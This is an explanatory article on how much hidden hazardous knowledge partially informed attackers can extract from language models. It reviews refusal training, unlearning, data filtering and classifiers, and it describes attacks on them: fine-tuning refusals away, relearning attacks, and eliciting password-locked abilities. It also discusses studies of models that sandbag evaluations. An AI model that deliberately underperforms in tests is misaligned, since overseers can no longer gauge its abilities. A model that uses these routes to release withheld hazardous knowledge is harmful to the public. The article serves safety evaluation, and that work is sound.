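# How far partial expertise unlocks dangerous knowledge hidden in AI models

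## What does it mean for an AI model to know something it will not say?

In AI research, hidden knowledge is information that a model's weights contain but that the model does not reveal in ordinary use. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a typical language model, and they determine how the model responds to a user's text. Companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A chatbot that refuses looks a lot like one that doesn't know the answer, until someone gets past the refusal. People who already know part of a subject may be unusually good at doing that, or at using the information they get.

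### How knowledge gets into the weights

A language model acquires most of what it knows in pretraining, the first stage of training. The training procedure takes a stretch of text, has the model assign a probability to every possible next word, and then adjusts the model's weights so that the actual next word becomes slightly more probable. It repeats this across trillions of words. The model learns that the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948 without anyone entering that fact, because texts about the WHO's founding tend to contain that year, and weights that make "1948" likely in that spot predict better than weights that do not. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) treats a factual question as a conditional probability, p(answer | question), and the model's knowledge as the patterns that make the right answer probable.

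How often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it, according to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025). In experiments with *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing facts from training text into a model, the model kept both learning and forgetting facts as pretraining continued. Training never produces a list of the facts a model has learned, so a developer who wants to know whether it holds some piece of information has to test for it, and the result depends on the test.

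After pretraining, developers turn the raw text predictor into an assistant, largely through fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research suggesting that fine-tuning may mostly teach a model to extract knowledge it gained in pretraining, and that it teaches new facts slowly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as also hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it. A finished model's safe behavior is therefore good evidence about the short, late stage of its training but rather weak evidence about the long pretraining before it.

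### What counts as knowing

"Know" is a slippery word for a machine, and Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave it a definition that a researcher can compute. Take a question, say the capital of France, and form every pair of a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Then score the answers using the model, and count:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

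A K of 1 means perfect knowledge of that fact under that scoring method. The scores can be external, based on the probabilities the model assigns to words, or internal, based on a simple classifier that reads the model's intermediate computations. If the internal scores rank answers better than any external score does, the model has knowledge that it does not express.

The study tested this on three open-weight models with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The internal measure of knowledge was on average 40% higher than the external one, ranging from 14% higher for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the internal measure ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The classifier was trained on different facts from those in the test, so it could not simply have memorised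 the answers, though four kinds of fact are a narrow sample. Nobody had tried to make these models withhold such facts, so some gap between what a model encodes and what it produces appears to be normal even before any safety measure is applied.

### Four protections

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model that will not give the dates of twentieth-century events. Deeb and Roger (2024) built a test set of such dates in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, which is also the source of the WHO example. The developer has four main tools, which act on different things.

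Refusal training is the most familiar reason a model won't say what it knows. The developer fine-tunes the model on demonstrations and human ratings until it politely declines to answer a question about a date. This changes what the model tends to say but, as far as anyone can tell, does little to what it knows. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, tested for this difference in 26 models, using 864 survey questions on values and opinions in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Whenever a model refused, they compared the probabilities it had assigned to the permitted answers at that moment with the survey responses of people in that country. On the 29 most sensitive questions, the withheld answers matched the surveys slightly better than the answers models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). In one model, OLMo-32B, refusals on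 those questions rose from 9% to 36% over three stages of training, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

The gap in matching scores is small, and it faded when Zahraei and colleagues widened the set from 29 questions to 222, so it seems limited to the few subjects that safety training targets directly. The scores also concern opinions rather than facts. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if refusal hides knowledge without removing it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, found a cruder example that was visible in the model's own output. On politically charged subjects, DeepSeek's final answers departed from the reasoning it had just written out and omitted key elements.

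Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains the finished model further so that it loses the dates but keeps everything else. Under Deeb and Roger's strict standard, unlearning succeeds only if the weights end up the same as they would have if the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead. The weights and the date then share zero mutual information, so nobody can recover the date from the weights by any means, and it counts as removed knowledge. Actual methods tend to fall short of this standard, and Deeb and Roger could recover most of the facts that the methods they tested had supposedly erased. Unlearning therefore often changes what a model tends to say rather than what it knows. Researchers are still trying to fix this. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) scores its method on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology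 and cyber knowledge, once after unlearning and again after retraining, to see whether the knowledge resurfaces.

When developers filter pretraining data, the model is never trained on the removed information. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually clear case in *A Language Model from 1913*, though they built their model for historians, with no safety purpose. They trained it only on English text from 1700 to 1913, so it has no knowledge of the WHO's founding to withhold. When they tested several models on 2,344 historical events, those trained on old text assigned lower probability to events after their cutoff than to earlier ones, whereas an ordinary modern model showed no such drop.

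However, filters miss some of what they are meant to remove. Luo and colleagues mention another model, with a cutoff of 1930, that could correctly name the US president of 1936. Old books carry modern library stamps, catalogue notes and editors' prefaces, and harmless text similarly contains scattered pieces of hazardous science. Casper and colleagues report that filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk in some studies but did not work in at least one other. They also leave open whether a model can piece together a filtered fact from the related material that remains. Of the four tools, filtering seems most likely to change what a model knows, provided the filter is good.

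The remaining tool does not change the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add separate programs, called classifiers, to block questions that ask for a date and answers that contain one. The model may still produce "1948", but the answer is blocked before it reaches the user. Because these safeguards are separate from the model, evaluators can switch them off. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured what GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could do with such system-level safeguards off, and measured the safeguards themselves with them on. Companies also use this separation commercially, so two customers using much the same model can get very different answers. In August 2026, the reporters Baptista and Chen described Anthropic's Mythos as a version of its Claude Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity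 safeguards, open only to vetted organisations.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much each protection helps depends on who controls the computer running the model. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights and users can only send and receive text. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists an intermediate level of access, in which customers can fine-tune a model they cannot download. Some of the studies in which fine-tuning undid a model's safeguards used such services. Theft would also blur the line between hosted and open-weight models, since the thief could use a stolen hosted model as an open-weight one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

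Once a model's weights are public, whoever runs it can leave out the classifiers, because they are separate programs. Refusal training is part of the weights, so a downloaded model still refuses at first, but whoever holds the copy can train the refusals away. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. This once took time and deep expertise, but according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, it became dramatically more accessible in the first half of 2026, so an attacker now needs less expertise to remove this particular protection.

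Unlearning also stays with the weights when someone copies a model, but it protects only to the extent that it actually removed the knowledge. Filtering the training data holds up best, because it leaves no hidden knowledge to uncover, and the person with the copy has to find what is missing elsewhere. Even then, Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the most a developer can hope for is to make the work onerous. A developer also cannot take back a release of the weights. OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found it excessively flattering, but it cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

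This matters because open-weight models are only somewhat weaker than hosted ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks when it tested them, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming security flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. It was well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%.

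### What a partially informed attacker brings

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, by prompting, examples, tools or further training. What a model shows depends on its weights and on the effort and skill of whoever is eliciting it. The result of a failed test is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability. CAISI similarly warns that its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 give only a lower bound on how easy misuse is, because they measure misuse through prompting alone.

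A separate concept, uplift, is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. A model can know a fact, such as the year the WHO was founded, and tell it to anyone who asks, but provide no uplift because the fact is easy to find in an encyclopaedia.

A partially informed attacker is someone who wants to cause harm and has some relevant knowledge, but not enough to succeed alone. The term covers many people, from a student two years into a degree to a professional from a neighbouring field. The phrase "some relevant knowledge" also combines three things that work quite differently.

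One kind of partial expertise is knowing some of the facts. A person who already has some of the withheld dates needs fewer from the model. Less obviously, and more worryingly, they can also use the facts they know to draw others out of the model. In Deeb and Roger's set-up, the attacker has part of the erased set and uses it to try to recover the rest.

Another is judgement, which means asking good questions and noticing when an answer is wrong. Someone who knows the period would doubt an answer that dates NATO to 1939, even without remembering the real year, while a newcomer would accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of asking a model whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old with several conditions that favour opposite decisions. The model's reply reads well, but only someone with medical training can tell whether it is right. Judgement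 also has limits. When Gekhman and colleagues generated many answers to each question and used their inside score to pick the best, results improved by 12% over the model's default answer. A further 40% improvement stayed out of reach because the right answers never appeared among the candidates. Similarly, a discerning user can only choose from the answers the model produces.

Then there is practical skill, much of it tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. An example is a historian's ability to read faded handwriting in an archive. A model can explain how to do this, but someone who reads the explanation will still do it badly for some time. This kind of skill probably matters more in laboratory work than in computer work.

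How much a little expertise helps someone get from a model depends partly on whether the withheld knowledge is still in its weights. Suppose someone knows 10 of 100 withheld dates. If the other 90 have been erased from the weights, that person still has only 10. But if the 90 are merely hidden, and the known 10 can help recover them, the same person might end up with 80.

How much a model raises a person's chance of success at a whole task can depend on what they can already do. In an invented example, success requires facts, judgement and skill together, so the chances multiply, and a model raises the chance of having the right facts from 0.2 to 0.8. A novice with a 0.1 chance of having each of the other two goes from an overall chance of 0.002 to 0.008. A person with a 0.7 chance for each goes from 0.098 to 0.392. Both overall chances quadruple, but the second person's rises 49 times as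 much in absolute terms. A specialist who already had all the facts gains nothing, so the largest gain would go to someone between the novice and the specialist.

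## How do researchers tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge?

A person who has 10 of the withheld dates could end up with 10 or with 80, depending on whether the model has lost the other dates or they are only hidden. Nobody can tell which by looking at the weights. Asking the model doesn't settle it either, because it can give the same wrong answer in both cases. Deeb and Roger's test puts an evaluator in the position of a partially informed attacker. The evaluator gets some of the facts that a developer wanted the model to lose, retrains the model on them, and checks whether other facts that can't be guessed from these also come back.

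### What counts as removal

In the WHO example, unlearning removes the founding year only if the weights would have come out the same with a different year, apart from the randomness in any training. Write θ for the weights after training, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the right answer. Removal then means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An even choice between 1948 and 1949 carries one bit of uncertainty. If someone holding the weights can always work out the year, the weights and the answer share that whole bit. If the best anyone can do is to be right nine times in ten, they share about half a bit (0.53), and if nobody can beat a coin toss, they share nothing.

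Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require full removal, since a fact that is hard enough to reach may be safe in practice. They still aim for full removal because researchers struggle to measure how hard a fact is to reach and tend to overestimate it. Their definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. For example, anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out 1200 as its founding year, so a model's ability to do the same should not count against an unlearning method.

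### Known facts and held-out facts

Evaluators can't change a historical fact, such as a founding year, to see how the model would differ, so they have to estimate whether knowledge was hidden or removed. Deeb and Roger randomly split a list of facts into two parts, T and V. The developer applies unlearning to both. The evaluator then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and scores it on V.

A model that hides facts has probably learned a general tendency not to answer a certain kind of question. Training on T should weaken that tendency for the questions in V too, so the model starts answering them correctly even though the evaluator never supplied those answers. If the answers are no longer in the weights, training on T should not recover the ones in V.

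This only works if the facts in V can't be learned from the facts in T. Otherwise, the evaluator would mistake what the model just learned for something it already knew. For example, someone who learns when Apollo 11 took off can guess the date of the first Moon landing to within days, so one of those facts must not be in T while the other is in V. An acceptable pair from the original paper is Juan Carlos I becoming king of Spain in 1975 and Pac-Man being released in 1980.

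Training and test questions can be less independent than they look. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, checked this on TOFU, a popular set of questions about 200 invented authors. They took a model that predates TOFU, trained it on some of the questions and tested it on others. Learning facts about one invented author shouldn't help a model answer questions about another, yet scores on the held-out questions rose significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can exploit, so a retrained model could appear to recover knowledge it never had. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a model infers an apparently erased fact from connected facts it still holds, even with low confidence.

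Deeb and Roger checked for this with random names and random birth years. A model that had never seen these birth years before training on T scored at most 31.2% on V, where guessing gives 25%.

### The 2024 experiment

They used four sets of facts, each with 628 questions in T and 157 in V:

- *Years* pairs major events of the twentieth century with their dates.
- MMLU is a general examination covering dozens of subjects, which they regrouped into ten categories with little in common.
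- WMDP-Deduped is a reduced version of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. To get rid of overlapping questions, they cut 3,260 questions on biology and cyber security down to 785.
- *Random Birthdays* is the set of invented names. No model could know these in advance, so they first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

The main model was the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers tried three unlearning methods on it. Gradient difference runs training in reverse on the unwanted facts, so that the right answers become less likely, while training normally on text the model should keep. Random incorrect answer trains the model on false versions of each fact. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's intermediate computations whenever the unwanted subject comes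 up. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe this as flooding those computations with noise, which obscures the model's access to the knowledge. That sounds much more like hiding the knowledge than removing it.

For the main results, Deeb and Roger limited the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was meant to keep. They used ordinary sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, because suppressing a fact in only one format does not remove it.

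On the three sets of facts from pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy, whichever unlearning method was used. Stronger unlearning made little difference. In one run on *Years*, heavy use of RMU reduced accuracy on the material to be kept to 25%, the level of random guessing, and retraining still recovered the dates.

The test might catch only crude hiding, where a model stops answering a whole category of question. To find out, the researchers built a model whose knowledge they could be sure of. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some birthdays and keep giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining quickly returned it to 83%.

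Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining on one fact would then not help recover the others. The test also needs a list of separate facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming. A high score on V after retraining is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but a low score is weaker evidence that it was removed.

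### How to read a recovery rate

The 88% is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The original model gets the retraining too, because practice with the question format can raise anyone's score.

Take a set of questions like "When did Juan Carlos I become king of Spain?", each with four choices, here 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model, after retraining, scores 70.4%. The recovery rate is 70.4 ÷ 80, or 88%. But a model that knew no dates at all would still get a quarter of the questions right by luck, and its recovery rate would be 25 ÷ 80, or 31%. Zero on this scale is therefore not where one would expect it. Subtracting the guesses from both scores gives

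(70.4 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) = 45.4 ÷ 55 ≈ 83%

A model that can recall k dates out of 100 and guesses the rest gets k + (100 − k) ÷ 4 right on average. A score of 80 therefore means it can recall about 73 dates, and a score of 70.4 means about 61, so it recalls about 13 fewer after unlearning. The correction for guessing is small here, but it becomes large when an unlearning method works well.

Sampling error could also shift the results, but all three methods would still fail. With two runs of 157 questions each, an accuracy score could be off by up to about 5.5 percentage points, which in this example would move the recovery rate by about 7 points.

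### Facts that a model learns late

The exception was *Random Birthdays*, where the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer. If the original model had learned the birthdays almost perfectly, a model without that knowledge would have a recovery rate of 25% to 31%, so these two methods seem to have come fairly close to removing it.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse, while facts from pretraining may be stored more deeply. Researchers like to test unlearning on invented facts because they then know exactly what the model learned and when. But models learn hazardous science in pretraining, so a method that seems to remove invented facts taught through fine-tuning may only hide hazardous knowledge. The evidence for this difference comes from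 a single dataset. An earlier version accidentally listed some names twice with different birthdays, and retraining on that version did recover the information. After a reviewer's question exposed the mistake and it was corrected, retraining no longer did.

### Robust models and broken models

A larger comparison the following year, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), supported the main finding. It tested eight unlearning methods against 11 ways of recovering knowledge, using hazardous biology questions. Brief fine-tuning undid every method that left the model in working order. One method resisted, but it ruined the model, cutting its score on a conversation test from 0.78 to 0.12.

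Che and colleagues did not separate T from V in the same way, and some of their fine-tuning used biology papers, so a little reteaching is possible, though it seems unlikely to explain much because the training was so short. They also found that fine-tuning did at least as well as their best prompting attack on 64 of 65 models. Fine-tuning is therefore useful even for judging a hosted model, because it gives a cautious estimate of what someone might eventually extract with clever prompts.

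A small recovery after retraining is evidence that knowledge was removed only if the model had stopped answering beforehand and still works normally on other subjects. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a model whose general ability has collapsed is not meaningfully robust, however little it recovers. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three badly damaged versions of one Llama model regained no more than 1.2 percentage points after retraining. Versions that unlearning had barely affected also regained almost nothing, because they had lost very little in the first place.

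### Does the right letter count as knowledge?

Most of these results come from multiple-choice tests, which some researchers think overstate how much knowledge returns. One analyst restored part of the accuracy that unlearned versions of Llama 3 had lost on hazardous biology questions, then had the models write out their reasoning. For the two versions examined most closely, the analyst judged only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers genuine, meaning that the explanation supported the choice. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the answer, gave it no support or made no sense.

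Feng and colleagues likewise found that results depend on the format. One type of optimised prompt almost restored the original score when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but did little when they scored the text of the answers. They also suspect that such prompts contain some of the answers. They estimate that the correct answers in one published attack amounted to about 1,430 bits of information, and that a prompt of that length can hold about 1,500. When they built a similar prompt from a model that had memorised the test, it raised the score of an ordinary model, which had not undergone unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. This second problem does not affect Deeb and Roger's results in the same way, because their evaluator never sees the answers in V.

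For comparison with the 40–47% figure, only 60% to 63% of explanations passed on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, so much of the nonsense comes from damage that unlearning did to the models. The samples were also small.

More importantly, removal is defined by whether the knowledge is still in the model, so an objection about how useful the knowledge is doesn't show that it was removed. If a model picks the right letter on multiple-choice questions far more often than chance, for facts that nobody has given it, its weights contain information about the answers, whatever it writes underneath. Someone who asks that model an open question may get very little, but someone who can already narrow the question to four plausible answers and tell a sound explanation from a confused one would get more. The model may therefore be more useful to a person with partial expertise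 than to a novice.

### Do newer methods remove more?

The 88% figure is for methods from 2024. Newer methods do much better on the same kind of test, largely because researchers worked out why the older ones failed.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) explains why retraining can restore an unlearned fact. Unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Most ways of making the word "Paris" less likely damage something general, such as the model's grasp of what a capital is. Retraining on other capitals repairs this general knowledge, which also restores the fact about Paris. Over 50 runs, forgetting that occurred before general performance had dropped by 0.1% survived retraining, while later forgetting usually did not. Deeb and Roger had allowed a drop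 of 5%. CIR removes the parts of each weight change that are common to many texts and applies only the rest, which is more specific to the fact.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, put a similar idea into mathematical form. A model's internal activity varies a great deal along a few directions that many texts share, and only slightly along a great many others. For each direction they derive an approximation:

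share of the change that retraining reverses ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² t)

Here σ² is the variance of the activity in that direction, t is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, retraining that undoes 99% of the change along the first undoes only about 4.5% along the second. Older methods make most of their changes along the high-variance directions, where retraining reverses them most easily, so Xiao and colleagues push the changes into the low-variance ones. The derivation treats the model as roughly linear, which it isn't, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the derivation.

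They repeated the T and V test on Llama 3.1, combining their method with Sondej and Yang's. The scores below are the percentage of correct answers on V, where guessing would get about 25%.

| Facts | Original model | RMU after retraining | Newest combination after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Years* | 68.4 | 64.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 49.8 | 26.4 |
| WMDP cyber | 57.6 | 54.6 | 31.6 |

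After correcting for guessing, about 91% of the original model's accuracy on dates survives RMU and retraining, compared with about 14% with the newest combination. Without the correction, the combination's figure would be 45%, which understates how well the method works. Its corrected figure is about 4% for biology and about 20% for cyber. General ability, measured by MMLU, fell by less than 1.5 points. These percentages are not strictly comparable with the 2024 ones, because Xiao and colleagues average the probability the model gives to the right answer instead of counting right answers, and they did not retrain the original model.

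They also tried a stronger attack that used the original model's internal activity as a guide. A real attacker who had the original model wouldn't need the unlearned one, but the attack is a good stress test. Scores still reached only 28.0% for biology and 28.7% for cyber.

This is a real improvement, so we can no longer safely generalise that unlearning only hides knowledge, but its extent is less clear. Holding out a fifth of the questions leaves about 29 in biology and 41 in cyber, so differences of a few points mean little. The models have eight or nine billion weights, far fewer than the leading ones. Xiao and colleagues did not test prompts designed to get past safeguards, and RMU had also withstood many automated attacks before people got past it by hand.

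*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares its models with one trained only on the data they were supposed to keep, which is about as close as researchers can get to a model that never knew the facts. One version stayed close to that reference throughout retraining. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) makes a similar comparison and finds that a model can match a never-taught one on the wordings used in unlearning but still reveal the fact when someone rephrases the question. For one common family of methods, testing with rephrased questions ruled out 77% to 87% of the candidate models.

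### Looking inside the model

Retraining a model takes a lot of computing and reveals only the knowledge that particular attack can reach. Looking for suppressed knowledge directly in the model's internal activity should take less. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Geometry of Ignorance* by comparing a question about a subject such as Harry Potter with the same question after replacing the names that identify the subject. Subtracting the model's internal activity on the second question from its activity on the first leaves roughly what the model associates with the subject. They repeated this over many questions. The differences should point in much the same direction if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

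Researchers compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors, and their best internal measures distinguished the two sets in all ten models they tested. Unlearning could stop a model from giving correct answers without changing this difference much. In one Llama model, answers about the forgotten subject no longer had any overlap with the correct ones, but some of the internal measures had barely changed.

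The method did less well at predicting whether an attacker can recover a particular unlearned fact, which is harder than recognising a famous wizard. Across three models, three subjects and five unlearning methods, the best correlations with an attack's success were around 0.5, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. For one of the four attacks, no measure gave a reliable signal. More scattered activity went with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt, but with more recovery under two other attacks, so an evaluator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell whether scatter is a good sign. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites a similar result from other researchers, whose internal measure predicted recovery across models but could not reliably predict which facts would return.

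Peleg and colleagues point out that nobody has a true standard to check such measures against. That standard would be a model trained from scratch on data provably filtered of everything about the subject, and such models cost too much to train routinely. For now, their measure may serve as a quick screen before a proper attack, but it can't replace one.

Deeb and Roger's attack is less useful for judging what real people could recover, because their evaluator starts with four fifths of the facts (628 out of 785). That makes sense for testing whether knowledge is still in the weights, but few partially informed attackers would know so much of what a developer had tried to erase. The 88% therefore shows how much knowledge was there to recover, not how much someone who starts with only a handful of facts would get.

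## How much can a few examples bring out?

Deeb and Roger retrained their models on hundreds of withheld facts, which someone who knows only a handful can't do. But a model may need very little training to use an ability it already has. In some experiments, training on one correct answer to one question restored most of a model's hidden ability. The training seems mainly to change which of its existing abilities the model uses, so the example doesn't need to contain the hidden knowledge.

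### Why one example can be enough

Suppose a model has learned the dates of 1,000 events but has 1,024 equally likely ways of responding when asked for one, and only one of those ways is to give the true date. An example consistent only with giving the true date removes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of uncertainty. Teaching the dates to a model that hasn't learned them takes far more information. If each event could fall in any of 100 years, each date carries log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, and 1,000 dates carry about 6,600. So if 10 bits are enough to make the model give all 1,000 dates, nearly all the information must already have been in the weights.

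Researchers first noticed something like this with examples in prompts. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) described such examples as a way to specify a task. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that models performed almost as well when the right answers in the examples were replaced with random ones. The examples still showed the model what kind of question and answer to expect, and it relied on pretraining for the rest. This suggests that examples in a prompt may do little if the model never learned the link between question and answer during pretraining.

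Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a way to measure the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is the number of bits by which the right answer surprises it. They then compare each loss with the average loss on new questions once training is over:

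excess description length = sum over all examples of (loss before training on that example − final loss on new questions)

If the loss starts at 10 bits and drops to zero after one example, the total is 10 bits, however many examples follow. If it instead falls by a tenth of a bit with each of 100 examples, the total is 505 bits. Both models start with the same loss, so distinguishing them requires training them.

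Their paper works with theory and toy models, while *Bits That Count*, from 2026, applies the same measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably, in many cases only a few bits from a single example. The changes to the model can be tiny too. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

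### Password-locked models

Naturally occurring hidden abilities are hard to study because researchers know of only a few cases and can't be sure how good the model really is. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, therefore hid abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when a question came with a password and to copy a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers could then measure how well the models did with the password and try to reach the same performance without the password.

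The five tasks were harmless: writing short programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and applying simple functions to rows of digits in a toy exercise. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration (a question with a correct worked answer) was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full answer is harder to memorise and more informative than a single letter, which carries at most two bits of information when there are four options.

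The examples also worked outside their own subject. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, it recovered as much performance on the others as if the examples had covered all of them. Programming examples helped restore mathematical ability, and vice versa. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent but usually strong, and it still occurred when each subject had its own password. One explanation the researchers offer is that "give the right answer" is a more prominent idea inside the model than "give the right answer in biology".

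If this holds for real hidden knowledge, an attacker who understands one part of a subject could use examples from that part to bring out another, as Deeb and Roger's evaluator did with unlearned facts. What the attacker already knows would then matter less than one might expect.

### Writing a right answer and recognising one

Greenblatt and colleagues also considered an evaluator who can tell whether an answer is right but can't write one. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts many problems, the evaluator marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was copying a model that hardly ever solved the problems, and it failed for models locked to produce random text.

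Someone who can only judge answers has to wait for the model to produce a good one. If a locked model gives a good answer once in ten attempts, the judge waits ten attempts on average, but if it gives one in a million, the average wait is a million. Some runs in these experiments used 32,000 marked answers, whereas a single demonstration was often enough when the evaluator could supply one. Gekhman and colleagues found that models ranked some facts first but never produced them in 1,000 attempts, which would leave a judge with nothing to reward.

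So being able to write a correct example appears to be more useful than being able to recognise one. With isolated facts, though, people already know any fact they can supply, so they gain only on the other questions, whose answers they don't know.

Judging a model's answers can still improve it a lot if the model sometimes succeeds on its own. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small model on one mathematics problem, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

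However, the model could usually solve that one problem before training began, and it made over a million attempts at it. The few problems that helped much less were ones it rarely got right. For some problems, part of the gain came from fixing the format of the answers. Training that only encouraged varied output, without marking any answers, raised the score by 27 points. Marking a million attempts is easy only when a computer can compare each one with an answer key. A person could read and judge only a tiny fraction of that number.

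Someone who can write examples, but not very good ones, is probably the closest match to partial expertise. When Greenblatt and colleagues took their demonstrations from a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than its demonstrator, but often well below what it could do with the password. More demonstrations did not close the gap. Even with correct examples, performance on the task of explaining mistakes in code stalled below the model's full ability, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate the style of the reference explanations.

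None of these experiments measured people. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the good demonstrations for programming and mathematics, and the MMLU examples used the official answers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that whether a developer's own elicitation attempts show the most that outsiders could achieve depends on how the two groups compare in labor and skills. Nobody has published that comparison for partially informed attackers using examples they wrote themselves.

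### Prompts, training and models that underperform in tests

Anyone with chat access can put examples in a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning on examples changes the weights, so the effect lasts, but it requires a copy of the model or a service that lets customers train it. Fine-tuning has been more reliable on locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues report that on MMLU, prompting with examples sometimes failed to restore full performance, while fine-tuning usually did. The comparison was somewhat biased against prompting, because they had trained the MMLU model to keep underperforming even when the prompt contained a correct example.

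Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a tougher test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using models that conceal their abilities in evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. To confuse the second team, the first gave odd habits to some models of both kinds.

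Prompting mostly misled the second team. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, but Cedar, one of the underperforming models, improved less than some of the honest ones. After 160 hours of work without any training, the team had classified one model in five correctly. Once they could fine-tune the models, they still classified only two correctly, though fine-tuning was much better at restoring abilities than at identifying which models were underperforming. A single correct demonstration of the task restored the full hidden performance of both underperforming models, but the researchers only established this for the second one, Oak, after the game.

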